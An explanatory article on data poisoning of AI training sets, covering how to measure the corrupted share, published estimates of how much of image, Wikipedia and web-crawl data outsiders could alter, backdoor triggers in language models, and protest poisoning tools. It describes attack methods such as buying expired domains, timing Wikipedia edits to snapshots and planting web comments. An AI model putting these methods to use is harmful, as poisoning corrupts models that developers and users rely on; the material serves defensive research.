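# Data poisoning: measuring the corrupted share of training data against a trusted original

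## Training data, poisoning and trusted originals

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data from which an AI model learns. Someone who can change or add to that data can change how the model behaves without altering the model directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines poisoning by the adversary's control of a subset of the training data, in which they insert or modify records.

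Someone who suspects such tampering can count how much of the data is affected if a copy from before the tampering survives. More often no such copy exists, and they have to estimate the amount using assumptions about what the attacker did.

### How a model learns from its data

A training dataset is a collection of records, such as images with captions, documents, or prompts with answers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is one of the simplest. Each record is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with a label giving the digit. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) used 8,000 of these records for training and another 2,000 for testing. The computer reads each picture as a row of 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel.

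Training turns those rows into a rule for predicting the label from the pixels. A typical model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For each picture *x* it produces a guess *f*(*x*), and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how far the guess lies from the label *y*. The training algorithm shifts the parameters until the average loss over all *n* records is as small as it can make it:

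$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

That sum treats every record the same way, whether it has a true label or a false one, an original picture or a doctored one. This makes poisoning possible. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued jointly with other American and allied agencies, makes a similar point that a model learns its decision rules from its training data, so anyone who tampers with the data also tampers with the rules.

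Learning from records with explicit answers is called supervised learning. Large language models start instead with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody has to write labels, because the next token in the text serves as the answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, which is why developers scrape text from all over the web. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set, typically prompts paired with good answers that people wrote for the purpose.

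A team can read a fine-tuning set and store it securely, but nobody reads 11 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Publishers of web datasets also often distribute only a list of addresses, whose content can change later, for instance when someone buys an expired domain. Fine-tuning sets are still vulnerable because developers may gather answers and ratings from many outside contributors, any of whom could be the attacker.

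### What poisoning is not

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sorts unintended changes in a model's output by whether an adversary caused them and by whether the cause lies in the model, its training data, or the input it receives during use. Poisoning is the case where an adversary causes the change through the training data.

Training data can also contain accidental errors, which involve no adversary. An annotator may label a 4 as a 9, a download may stop halfway, or a script may copy in the same page twice. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy. The EU's AI Act also separates accidental errors from attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, one paragraph covers the resilience of high-risk systems to errors and faults, and the next covers attacks, including data poisoning.

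That distinction is much less clear in a dataset than in theory, because comparing the dataset with an older copy shows that a record has changed but not why. Two quantities therefore need separate names. The altered fraction is the share of records that differ from the original for any reason, while the corrupted fraction is the share that an adversary changed or inserted. Suppose 600 of 8,000 pictures differ from the stored copy, 560 because a colleague re-saved them in another format and 40 because an attacker edited them. The altered fraction is then 7.5% and the corrupted fraction is 0.5%.

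The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb for telling poisoning from data drift, which is the slow change in the data a model receives once it is in use. Gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack. The rule is reasonable for attacks that severely damage a model's performance, but it is a poor guide to attacks that don't affect ordinary performance, which may be more worrying.

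Two other attacks are often reported alongside data poisoning but happen after training. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read while it works. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions an experiment in which such an attack made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. An adversarial example is an input modified slightly so that a trained model misjudges it, such as a stop sign marked so that a car's software classifies it as a speed-limit sign. Neither attack changes the training data, so even the most careful audit of that data would not detect them. Such an audit would also miss model poisoning, in which the attacker edits the parameters directly or tampers with the training process.

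### What attackers want and what they change

Most poisoning serves one of three aims, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. An attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, so that the classifier constantly confuses the two kinds of sign and is useless to its owner. The attacker may instead want it to fail on chosen inputs, so that it classifies one particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign but handles nearly everything else correctly. The third aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that the classifier shows only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. It would then classify any stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

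Backdoors work in language models too. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which researchers put the trigger word "sudo" into about 250 training documents, and the model learned to answer with gibberish whenever the word appeared. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats the backdoor as a special case of failure on chosen inputs. That is a reasonable definition, but a backdoor differs in practice because the trigger must appear in the model's input after training. An attacker who wants one stop sign misread has nothing left to do once training is over.

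The changes to the data also come in three common kinds:

- Wrong labels: a picture of a 7 stays as it was, but its label now reads 1.
- Added triggers: a picture of a 7 gets a small white square in one corner and the label 0.
- Clean-label changes: a picture of a speed-limit sign keeps its correct label but carries faint noise, which brings it close to a particular stop sign in the model's internal representation.

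Attackers use clean-label poisoning, in which every record still carries a label that a human would accept as correct, partly because they often cannot control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus software labels it.

An attacker's aim does not determine how they change the data. One early attack on spam filters, which Vassilev and colleagues also recount, ruined a filter's overall performance with correctly labelled records. The attackers padded spam with long runs of words from legitimate email, and these messages went into the training data as spam. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages.

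Khan and Abusager tested the two simpler changes side by side. For wrong labels, they picked training records at random and gave each a random incorrect digit. For the backdoor, they stamped a 3-by-3 white square in the bottom-right corner of training pictures and changed the label to 0. They then measured accuracy on untouched test pictures and, for the backdoor, the attack success rate. This is the share of test pictures of digits other than 0 that the model classified as 0 once the square was added. These are the MNIST results for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and for a random forest, which pools the votes of 100 decision trees.

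| Training data | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, random forest | Attack success, logistic regression | Attack success, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.05% | 94.75% | – | – |
| 5% wrong labels | 87.65% | 94.20% | – | – |
| 20% wrong labels | 83.00% | 94.00% | – | – |
| 5% with trigger | 90.10% | 94.80% | 98.56% | 100% |
| 20% with trigger | 89.80% | 94.25% | 98.84% | 100% |

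In the 5% rows (roughly 400 records), wrong labels lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Records with the white square didn't lower its accuracy (it got one more of the 2,000 test pictures right), but they gave the attacker almost complete control over how it classified any picture with a square in the corner. Even 1,600 wrong labels lowered the random forest's accuracy by only three quarters of a point.

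This small study used one random draw per condition, a conspicuous trigger and no neural networks, and it gave the attacker control of 5% of the data, which is a lot. The exact figures will not carry over to a large model. The experiment still shows that a good test score does not guarantee good training data, so defenders have to examine the data itself.

### What the defender has to compare with

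How much the defender can establish from that examination depends on what they have besides the suspect dataset, and there are four possible cases.

| The defender holds | The question they can answer |
|---|---|
| A full stored copy of the original | Which records changed, and how? |
| Hashes of the original only | Which records are no longer identical? |
| A clean reference sample | What corrupted share would explain how the suspect dataset differs from clean data? |
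| Nothing trusted | Which records look out of place among the others? |

A trusted original is a stored copy of the dataset, or of its hashes, made before any tampering could have occurred. With the full copy, the defender can compare the two versions record by record and calculate the exact fraction altered. A person can also inspect both versions of each changed record and try to separate re-saved pictures from doctored ones, which helps estimate the corrupted fraction. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the copy. The NSA advises signing original versions cryptographically, having whoever makes a revision sign it too, and logging changes in an append-only ledger. None of this helps if the data was already poisoned when it arrived, because the copy will contain the same poisoned records.

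Keeping full copies of large datasets is expensive, so a defender can store cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash, so the hashes for a billion images fit into 32 gigabytes. Vassilev and colleagues and the NSA both recommend that publishers of web data release a hash for each item, and that whoever downloads the item recompute the hash and compare. But hashes don't show the defender what the original looked like, and a cropped photograph fails the check just as a poisoned one does. The altered fraction is still exact, but it is only an upper limit on the corrupted fraction. If the publisher hashed the whole dataset as a single file, the defender learns only whether anything has changed.

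A reference sample is a smaller set of records that the defender believes to be clean, drawn from the same source as the suspect dataset. Its records are not earlier versions of the suspect ones, so the defender can only compare the two sets as populations. The defender treats the suspect dataset as a mixture of clean and corrupted data, which statisticians call a contamination model, and estimates the proportions of each. The estimate has a margin of error, and it can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning, for example if the sample is a year old and clean data from that source has since changed. Verified records can also help identify bad ones; *SAGE* (2026) is a method that uses verified examples to clean poisoned training data.

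The fourth position is the usual one for text and images taken straight from the web. According to the NSA guidance, a web crawl has no original curated version to which anyone could have attached hashes, so a defender has to search the suspect dataset for records that stand apart from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues state that such methods assume poisoned records typically differ from regular ones. They also report that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. The share of records that a detector flags therefore doesn't measure the corrupted fraction, since it will include some unusual clean records and miss some poisoned ones that look ordinary. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between websites instead, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites,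 which forces the attacker to poison many of them. This also discards honest but rare material.

The developer of a single language model can easily be in several of these positions at once. They might have a full copy of the fine-tuning set, hashes for a downloaded image collection and nothing for the web crawl. One percentage for all the training data would then combine an exact count, an upper limit and something close to a guess.

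## How attackers alter training data and how much they can reach

An attacker rarely has access to the dataset they want to poison, so they have to alter something that a developer will later collect, such as a picture on a website, an encyclopedia article or the comments under a blog post. Researchers have measured the reachable share of several datasets, meaning the share that an outsider could alter this way with a given budget or set of tools. The corrupted fraction is the share that an attacker has actually altered.

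The share of a dataset that an attacker could alter (the reachable share) can be much larger than the share actually altered (the corrupted fraction). Suppose a collection holds 400 million pictures and $1,000 would buy control over 200,000 of them. The reachable share is 0.05%. If an attacker buys that control and replaces 1,000 pictures, the corrupted fraction is 0.00025%. If nobody buys it, the corrupted fraction is zero. Most published figures are for the reachable share, because researchers can measure it without poisoning anything.

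### Datasets published as lists of addresses

Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so users download the pictures from the original websites. LAION-5B, one such list, has five billion entries, and its pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. This size, along with copyright and privacy concerns, discourages maintainers from handing out copies.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named attacks that exploit changes to those websites split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address. The attacker controls only the picture and must use existing captions, because the captions are stored in the list.

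The owner of a website can swap its pictures at any time. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know how much a stranger could take over, so they looked at expired domains. A domain name is a lease, and when the holder stops paying, anyone can register it. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed to find it. They counted it as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale, leaving out domains that a speculator already owned. They then ranked the buyable domains by pictures per dollar and added them up until they had spent an imaginary $1,000. They later added three datasets from 2023. These are seven of the thirteen, and the figures in the last two columns are minimums:

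| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
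| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |

Older datasets have generally lost more of their domains, so a larger share of each is for sale, but that share amounts to fewer pictures. For PubFig, 0.32% is about 190 pictures, while 0.01% of LAION-2B-en is more than 230,000. Across all thirteen datasets, the buyable share ranges from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. The paper's text gives a slightly different range, 0.02% to 0.79%, for the original ten. Controlling 0.01% of any of the datasets would have cost less than $60 a year at July 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 41,000 pictures.

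A new dataset has the same problem from the start. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and on that day an attacker could have bought 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the early ones had lapsed by then.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards, so Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. To separate dataset users from ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. Their servers answered every request with an error message, so nobody received an altered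 picture.

The researchers altered pictures in a copy of LAION-400M on their own machines. For each of 20 targets, they replaced 1,000 pictures hosted on domains that were available to buy, and this changed how the trained model classified most of the targets. They replaced at most 20,000 pictures in total, or about 0.005% of the dataset, which is a tenth of the share they could have controlled by buying $1,000 worth of domains.

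These percentages date from 2022 and 2023 and are not current, because domains constantly lapse and change hands. Six of the datasets have since gained hashes of the image contents to guard against the attack. The researchers looked for signs that someone had already carried it out and found none.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Half of the edits they revert are gone within about five minutes, although a minority last much longer and raise the average to two and a half hours. An attacker who edits an article at a random moment is therefore unlikely to affect a training set.

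Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so developers train on the snapshots it offers of the whole encyclopedia. Whatever an article contains when it is captured stays in that snapshot for good. In 2022 the English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several processes worked through the articles in a fixed order for nearly a day, at a speed that hardly varied between snapshots, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict an article's capture time to within about half an hour. An attacker who knows this time can edit the article just before the capture, leaving volunteers little time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

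Such an edit can fail in two ways. It comes too late if the article has already entered the snapshot, and too early if someone reverts it before the capture. The researchers knew each true capture time only as an interval, so they assumed the worst on both counts. In simplified notation, their estimate for a set *D* of articles is

$$\text{reachable share} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} (1 - \ell_i)(1 - r_i)$$

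where ℓ is 1 if the edit falls after the earliest moment at which the article could have been captured (and 0 otherwise), and *r* is the probability that someone reverts it before the latest such moment. They took the reversion times from 18 months of edit history, from January 2021 to June 2022, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. With the best choice of timing, the formula gave 6.5% for the English Wikipedia.

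The 6.5% figure is more useful as a success rate for a small number of edits than as the share of Wikipedia that anyone could realistically poison. It is an average over all articles, so someone who made 1,000 edits could expect about 65 to reach the snapshot, but an attacker would have to edit every article to alter 6.5% of the snapshot's articles. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked the best timing with hindsight and left out rate limits and bans on offending addresses, which would stop a mass attack long before it reached every article. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again after a reversion.

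The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got between 0.95% and 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to capture and the capture times are more predictable. They say such high rates are unlikely to occur. But datasets in smaller languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia, so even a few lasting edits make up more of the training text.

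Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia's servers, has since ended the mid-month snapshot, in January 2026, which halves the opportunities for an attack (Wikimedia, 2026). It also began publishing a new kind of export and deprecated the older files that contain every page or every past revision. According to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the new exports draw on a table of page content in its data store, so the old timing calculation may not apply to them. The file that bundles the articles and templates still comes from the old system, and staff said they had no plan to remove it.

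Carlini and colleagues had recommended two other defences, which Wikimedia didn't mention when it announced the new schedule. One is to capture articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when to edit a given article. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and volunteers need 2.5 hours to catch an edit, this would protect roughly 90% of the articles (1 − 2.5/24). The other is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave about a fifth as much vandalism. Neither defence would help against an edit so subtle that nobody reverts it.

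### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open pretraining collection behind the Olmo models, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many of those pages let visitors leave comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted by an attacker would end up in the finished training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, divides this process into three steps and multiplies their probabilities.

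The first step is to find a page with a comment section. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive from late 2025 and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

Next, the text has to survive the conversion from web page to plain text, which strips out menus and other clutter. Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. After they ran the extraction program that Dolma 3 uses, 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the text.

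Last come the filters. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed a set of rules about such things as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the filter for English, and 47.1% of the English pages passed a quality classifier. Multiplying the three gives 5.5%. The whole estimate is then

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. (The researchers' introduction gives 0.15%.) Out of a million crawled pages, some 34,000 have comments, about 24,400 of those still contain the planted text after extraction, and about 1,340 make it through the filters.

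Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of the pages that went into the pipeline and Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents that came out. Filters discard most web pages, whether or not they contain a planted comment. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through three other public pipelines in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, and the pipelines kept between 0.2% and 15.3% of them. If Dolma 3's filters kept one page in ten, the 1,340 pages would make up 1.3% of the finished documents. The planted text would still be a much smaller share of the words, since each comment is a few dozen words on a longer page.

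Other assumptions push the estimate up. It assumes an attacker can post on every page with comments, although many sites require an account, moderate submissions or have closed the discussion. In a larger sample, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If those pages pass through the pipeline at the same rate as the rest, an attacker without accounts could reach about 0.03% of crawled pages. The researchers posted only to copies of the WordPress blogging software on their own machines, which tells us little about how spam filters on live sites would handle large numbers of automated comments.

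To get *n* poisoned documents into the final collection, an attacker would have to try about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the estimated inclusion probability. With *p* at 0.13%, 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 pages chosen at random from the crawl. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. They also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the public filters, but this didn't significantly improve the comments' survival.

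The content of the comment can matter more than how carefully the attacker words it. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When the researchers added such a step, claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents, but a nonsense trigger word survived in only 6.7% and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Combined with the earlier steps, this rewriting would lower the reachable share to about 0.09% for the claims and below 0.01% for the trigger word. These figures all depend on one pipeline, and another developer's filters could give quite different ones.

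Advertisements appear to be a poor way to get text into Common Crawl, even though advertisers can place text on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues examined 1,056,481 advertising slots on Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because browsers fill them by running a script after the page loads and Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts.

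The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page that the surrounding page can't read. About 5.6% contained readable text, but the researchers found only Google-generated topic suggestions and stray program code there, and nothing written by an advertiser. The probability of capture is therefore close to zero for the networks they studied, and so is the whole product, however many advertisements an attacker buys. This finding doesn't cover sponsored articles or other advertising that the website's owner places directly in the page.

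### People with inside access

All of these measurements concern attackers who are outsiders. Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone who maintains, collects or downloads a dataset behaves honestly, and Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can't touch the training pipeline.

How much data an insider can alter depends on their permissions. Someone who can write to the stored dataset can in principle alter all of it, including the captions, which a buyer of expired domains cannot change. A dishonest maintainer could also give different users different versions of the same list. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what maintainers distribute, so that users can check that they all received the same version.

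An attacker may need access to only part of the training data. A contractor who writes 300 of the 10,000 answers in a fine-tuning set controls 3% of it without breaking into anything. That is several times the share of any image dataset that an attacker could buy for $1,000. Surveys of web pages can't measure this kind of reach, so developers have to work it out from their own records of who contributed what.

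### Protest poisoning

Some people poison data openly, as a protest against AI companies. Poison Fountain is a web service that supplies faulty text and code for crawlers to collect. Website owners who support the project forward AI crawlers to it, and it generates a new page for every request. Futurism covered the launch in January 2026 and repeated a source's claim to The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Even if that is true, the project doesn't rely on anyone's access to a company's data.

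Zhang and colleagues checked how much of this material crawlers had collected. They identified eight public addresses supposed to serve it from discussions on Reddit, then looked up each one in the six monthly Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026. The archives held 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Another 495 came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages, and 55 came from a similar trap built by a blogger. The researchers found a further 4,353 documents on two websites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, but left them out of the main count because nobody had mentioned those sites on Reddit.

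Pages in Common Crawl may never reach a training set. To check whether any of these had, Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl archives up to June 2025. Poison Fountain started too late to be included. They found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents. The archives for that part of FineWeb held 36 maze pages, and the researchers' copy of FineWeb's filters let through 3% of such pages, so they would have expected to find about one.

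One document in 443 million is about 0.0000002%. That figure measures corruption that happened, whereas the 0.13% for comments estimates what could happen. The measured figure is also a minimum, because the search covered only a handful of known addresses and would miss any that an attacker kept secret. Searching for the text itself wouldn't work for Poison Fountain, because the service never serves a fixed set of pages to search for.

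So few pages may simply reflect how little of this material crawlers have fetched so far, because the filters don't reliably stop it. Zhang and colleagues collected or generated pages from each tool and ran them through copies of three public pipelines:

| Share of pages that survived | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
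| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's pages passed two of the three filtering pipelines more often than ordinary pages did. The comparison is tilted in their favor because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English, and the pipelines remove most pages in other languages. Still, the filters checked the form of a page, not whether it was true. Most of the Poison Fountain pages they removed failed a rule about the share of words containing a letter, and genuine technical documentation failed the same rule even more often.

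The filters of StarCoder2, a pipeline that prepares code as training data, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. But StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so the poisoned code would reach it only if somebody uploaded it to one.

Three annotators checked 322 of the service's documents by hand and found at least one error, such as a false fact or broken logic, in 68%. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the documents, so it is unclear what effect the faulty ones would have, or whether the rest could do any harm.

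Nightshade, a well-known tool from academic researchers, changes pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model learning to generate images. Zhang and colleagues cite a press report that people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. That count doesn't measure how many altered pictures people published, or how many of those model developers used. Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding by Nightshade's developers that fewer than 100 altered pictures can spoil a popular model's response to a particular prompt, and later work showing that simple processing, such as enlarging the pictures, weakens protections of this kind.

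Press coverage gives an impression of something larger. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement but doesn't measure it. Zhang and colleagues did count what people discuss. Of 3,312 Reddit posts about concrete actions against AI, 151, or 4.6%, concerned data poisoning. (They counted most posts about Nightshade separately, with other tools that alter images.)

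AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group for data poisoning had 46,000 followers, and that such groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo to state falsely in an AI summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is poor evidence of data poisoning because an AI search summary can repeat a false claim from pages it retrieves when someone asks a question, without any change to the model's training data.

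Harmful web content has probably reached commercial models without any protest movement. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) compared the malicious web domains that four models from three companies produced in their answers, and found 2,029 domains that all four had produced. The study attributes the overlap to scam pages so widespread that any large crawl would pick them up. It inferred this from the models' answers because the companies' training data is not public, and it does not estimate how much of that data is malicious. The scammers were presumably trying to deceive people and may not have thought about AI training.

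## What counts as a corrupted fraction

To check a claim that 3% of a dataset is corrupted, a reader needs to know which changes count as corruption, what the total includes, and whether the unit is a record or a token. Depending on these choices, the same attack can correctly be calculated as 3%, 4% or 7%.

### Edits, insertions and deletions

Suppose an attacker edits 100 of the 10,000 records in a trusted original, removes 300 others and adds 200 new ones. The suspect dataset now has 9,900 records. The attacker edited or added 300 of them, so 3.0% of the data a model would train on is corrupted. Measured against the original, the fraction is 4%, because 400 of the 10,000 trusted records have been changed or removed.

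Both figures follow from counting copies. Let *O*(*x*) be the number of times a record *x* occurs in the original and *S*(*x*) the number of times it occurs in the suspect dataset, with |*O*| and |*S*| as the total numbers of records. Then

$$\text{altered fraction} = \frac{\sum_x \max\big(0,\ S(x)-O(x)\big)}{|S|}$$

$$\text{lost share} = \frac{\sum_x \max\big(0,\ O(x)-S(x)\big)}{|O|}$$

An edit appears in both sums, because the new version is surplus in the suspect dataset and the old version is missing from it. The formulas don't require matching each edited record to its original, which helps a defender who has only a list of hashes and can't tell an edit from a deletion plus an unrelated insertion.

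The corrupted fraction has the same denominator but counts only the attacker's records. In the example, the attacker made every change, so the two fractions are equal.

Some researchers add insertions and deletions together. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measured an attack this way and counted an edit as two changes, which gives a third figure for the same tampering:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
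|---|---|---|
| Altered fraction | (100 + 200) / 9,900 | 3.0% |
| Lost share | (100 + 300) / 10,000 | 4.0% |
| Insertions plus deletions, relative to the original | (300 + 400) / 10,000 | 7.0% |

The defence splits the training data into parts according to a hash of each record, trains a separate classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. An inserted or deleted record affects one part and so at most one vote. An edit counts twice because it can take a record out of one part and put the new version into another, which affects two votes. On the MNIST digits, the defence guaranteed the classification of at least half the test pictures against more than 500 insertions or deletions, about 0.8% of the 60,000 training pictures. If an attacker edits pictures instead, the guarantee covers only about 250 edits, or 0.4%.

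Levine and Feizi built a variant to defend against attackers who change only labels. It ignores the label when it assigns a picture to a part, so a changed label counts once. The variant tolerated more than 600 changed labels.

Deletions need a separate figure. If an attacker only removes every picture of a stop sign in snow, all the remaining records are authentic, so the corrupted fraction is zero and the attack is visible only in the lost share.

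The same stated deletion rate can allow an attacker to remove different amounts of data, depending on how a paper defines it. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024), an attacker with a rate of 25% can remove a quarter of the records. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) defines the rate *e* so that at least 1/(1 + *e*) of the data survives, which means an attacker with a rate of 25% can remove at most a fifth.

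### Records and tokens

A collection of text might contain 999 ordinary documents of 500 tokens each and one document of 50,000 tokens that an attacker wrote. The corrupted fraction is 0.1% when measured in documents and about 9% when measured in tokens (50,000 out of 549,500).

The corrupted share can also be smaller when counted in pixels instead of pictures. Khan and Abusager stamped a white square on 5% of their training pictures. The square covered 9 of the 784 pixels in each, so they changed only about 0.06% of all the pixels in the dataset.

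*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the gibberish backdoor mentioned earlier, which took about 250 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, with 13 billion. The percentage was lower for the larger model because it trained on far more clean text with the same number of poisoned documents.

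Those percentages include some unaltered text. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters from a genuine document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The average of 1,680 tokens is higher than these lengths suggest, probably because the tokenizer used for the count splits the random text into more pieces than the tokenizer that supplied it. Two teams using different tokenizers could therefore get different percentages for the same files.

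Records are the natural unit for deciding how many items to inspect or discard. Tokens are closer to what a language model learns from, because it makes a prediction for each one, so a long document contributes more to training than a short one. A team that publishes only one of the two fractions should at least say which one and give the raw counts so that others can convert it.

### The contamination model

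All of these counts require an original. With only a clean reference sample, a defender uses the contamination model, which treats the suspect dataset as a set of random draws from a mixture:

$$F = (1-e)H + eQ$$

*H* is the distribution of clean records, meaning how often each kind of record turns up in untampered data from the source. *Q* is the distribution of the attacker's records, which the attacker can choose freely. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, is the probability that any record comes from *Q*, and *F* is the mixture that the defender observes. The statistician Peter Huber introduced this model in 1964.

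For example, each digit makes up roughly 10% of a clean collection of handwritten digits. Suppose 5% of the records come from an attacker who labels all of them 0, as in the white-square attack. The share of records labelled 0 is then 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 14.5%, and each other digit's share falls to 9.5%.

The *e* in this formula is the expected corrupted fraction, which can differ from the actual one. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that the model fixes the expected number of corrupted records but doesn't limit the actual number. With 10,000 records and *e* at 3%, the expected number is 300 and the standard deviation is about 17, so the actual number will usually be between 266 and 334. The difference hardly matters for a billion images, but in a fine-tuning set of 300 records, where the expected number is 9, the actual number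 could easily be anywhere from 3 to 15.

Counting records by who inserted them and comparing distributions also give different results when some of the attacker's records look clean. An attacker might insert 200 records, including 150 ordinary ones from the same source as cover. Counting by who inserted them gives 200, but comparing distributions would give a number nearer 50 because it can't separate the 150 cover records from the clean data.

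The observed mixture doesn't determine *e* on its own either. In *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods*, Wei and Varshney (2014) studied a related problem in which two groups of records each contain an unknown proportion of records from the other. They point out that, without further conditions, it is always possible that there is no contamination. The same holds here, because *F* might be what clean data from an unusual source looks like. Estimates of *e* therefore start from a reference sample, which gives the defender some information about *H*.

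### Attackers who choose which records to replace

In Huber's model the attacker adds records without seeing the clean ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts this with strong contamination, in which the attacker sees the data first and can remove records as well as add them. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) adopts a version in which the attacker inspects all *n* records and replaces up to *en* of them with arbitrary ones. The dataset stays the same size, and *e* now strictly limits how many records the attacker can corrupt.

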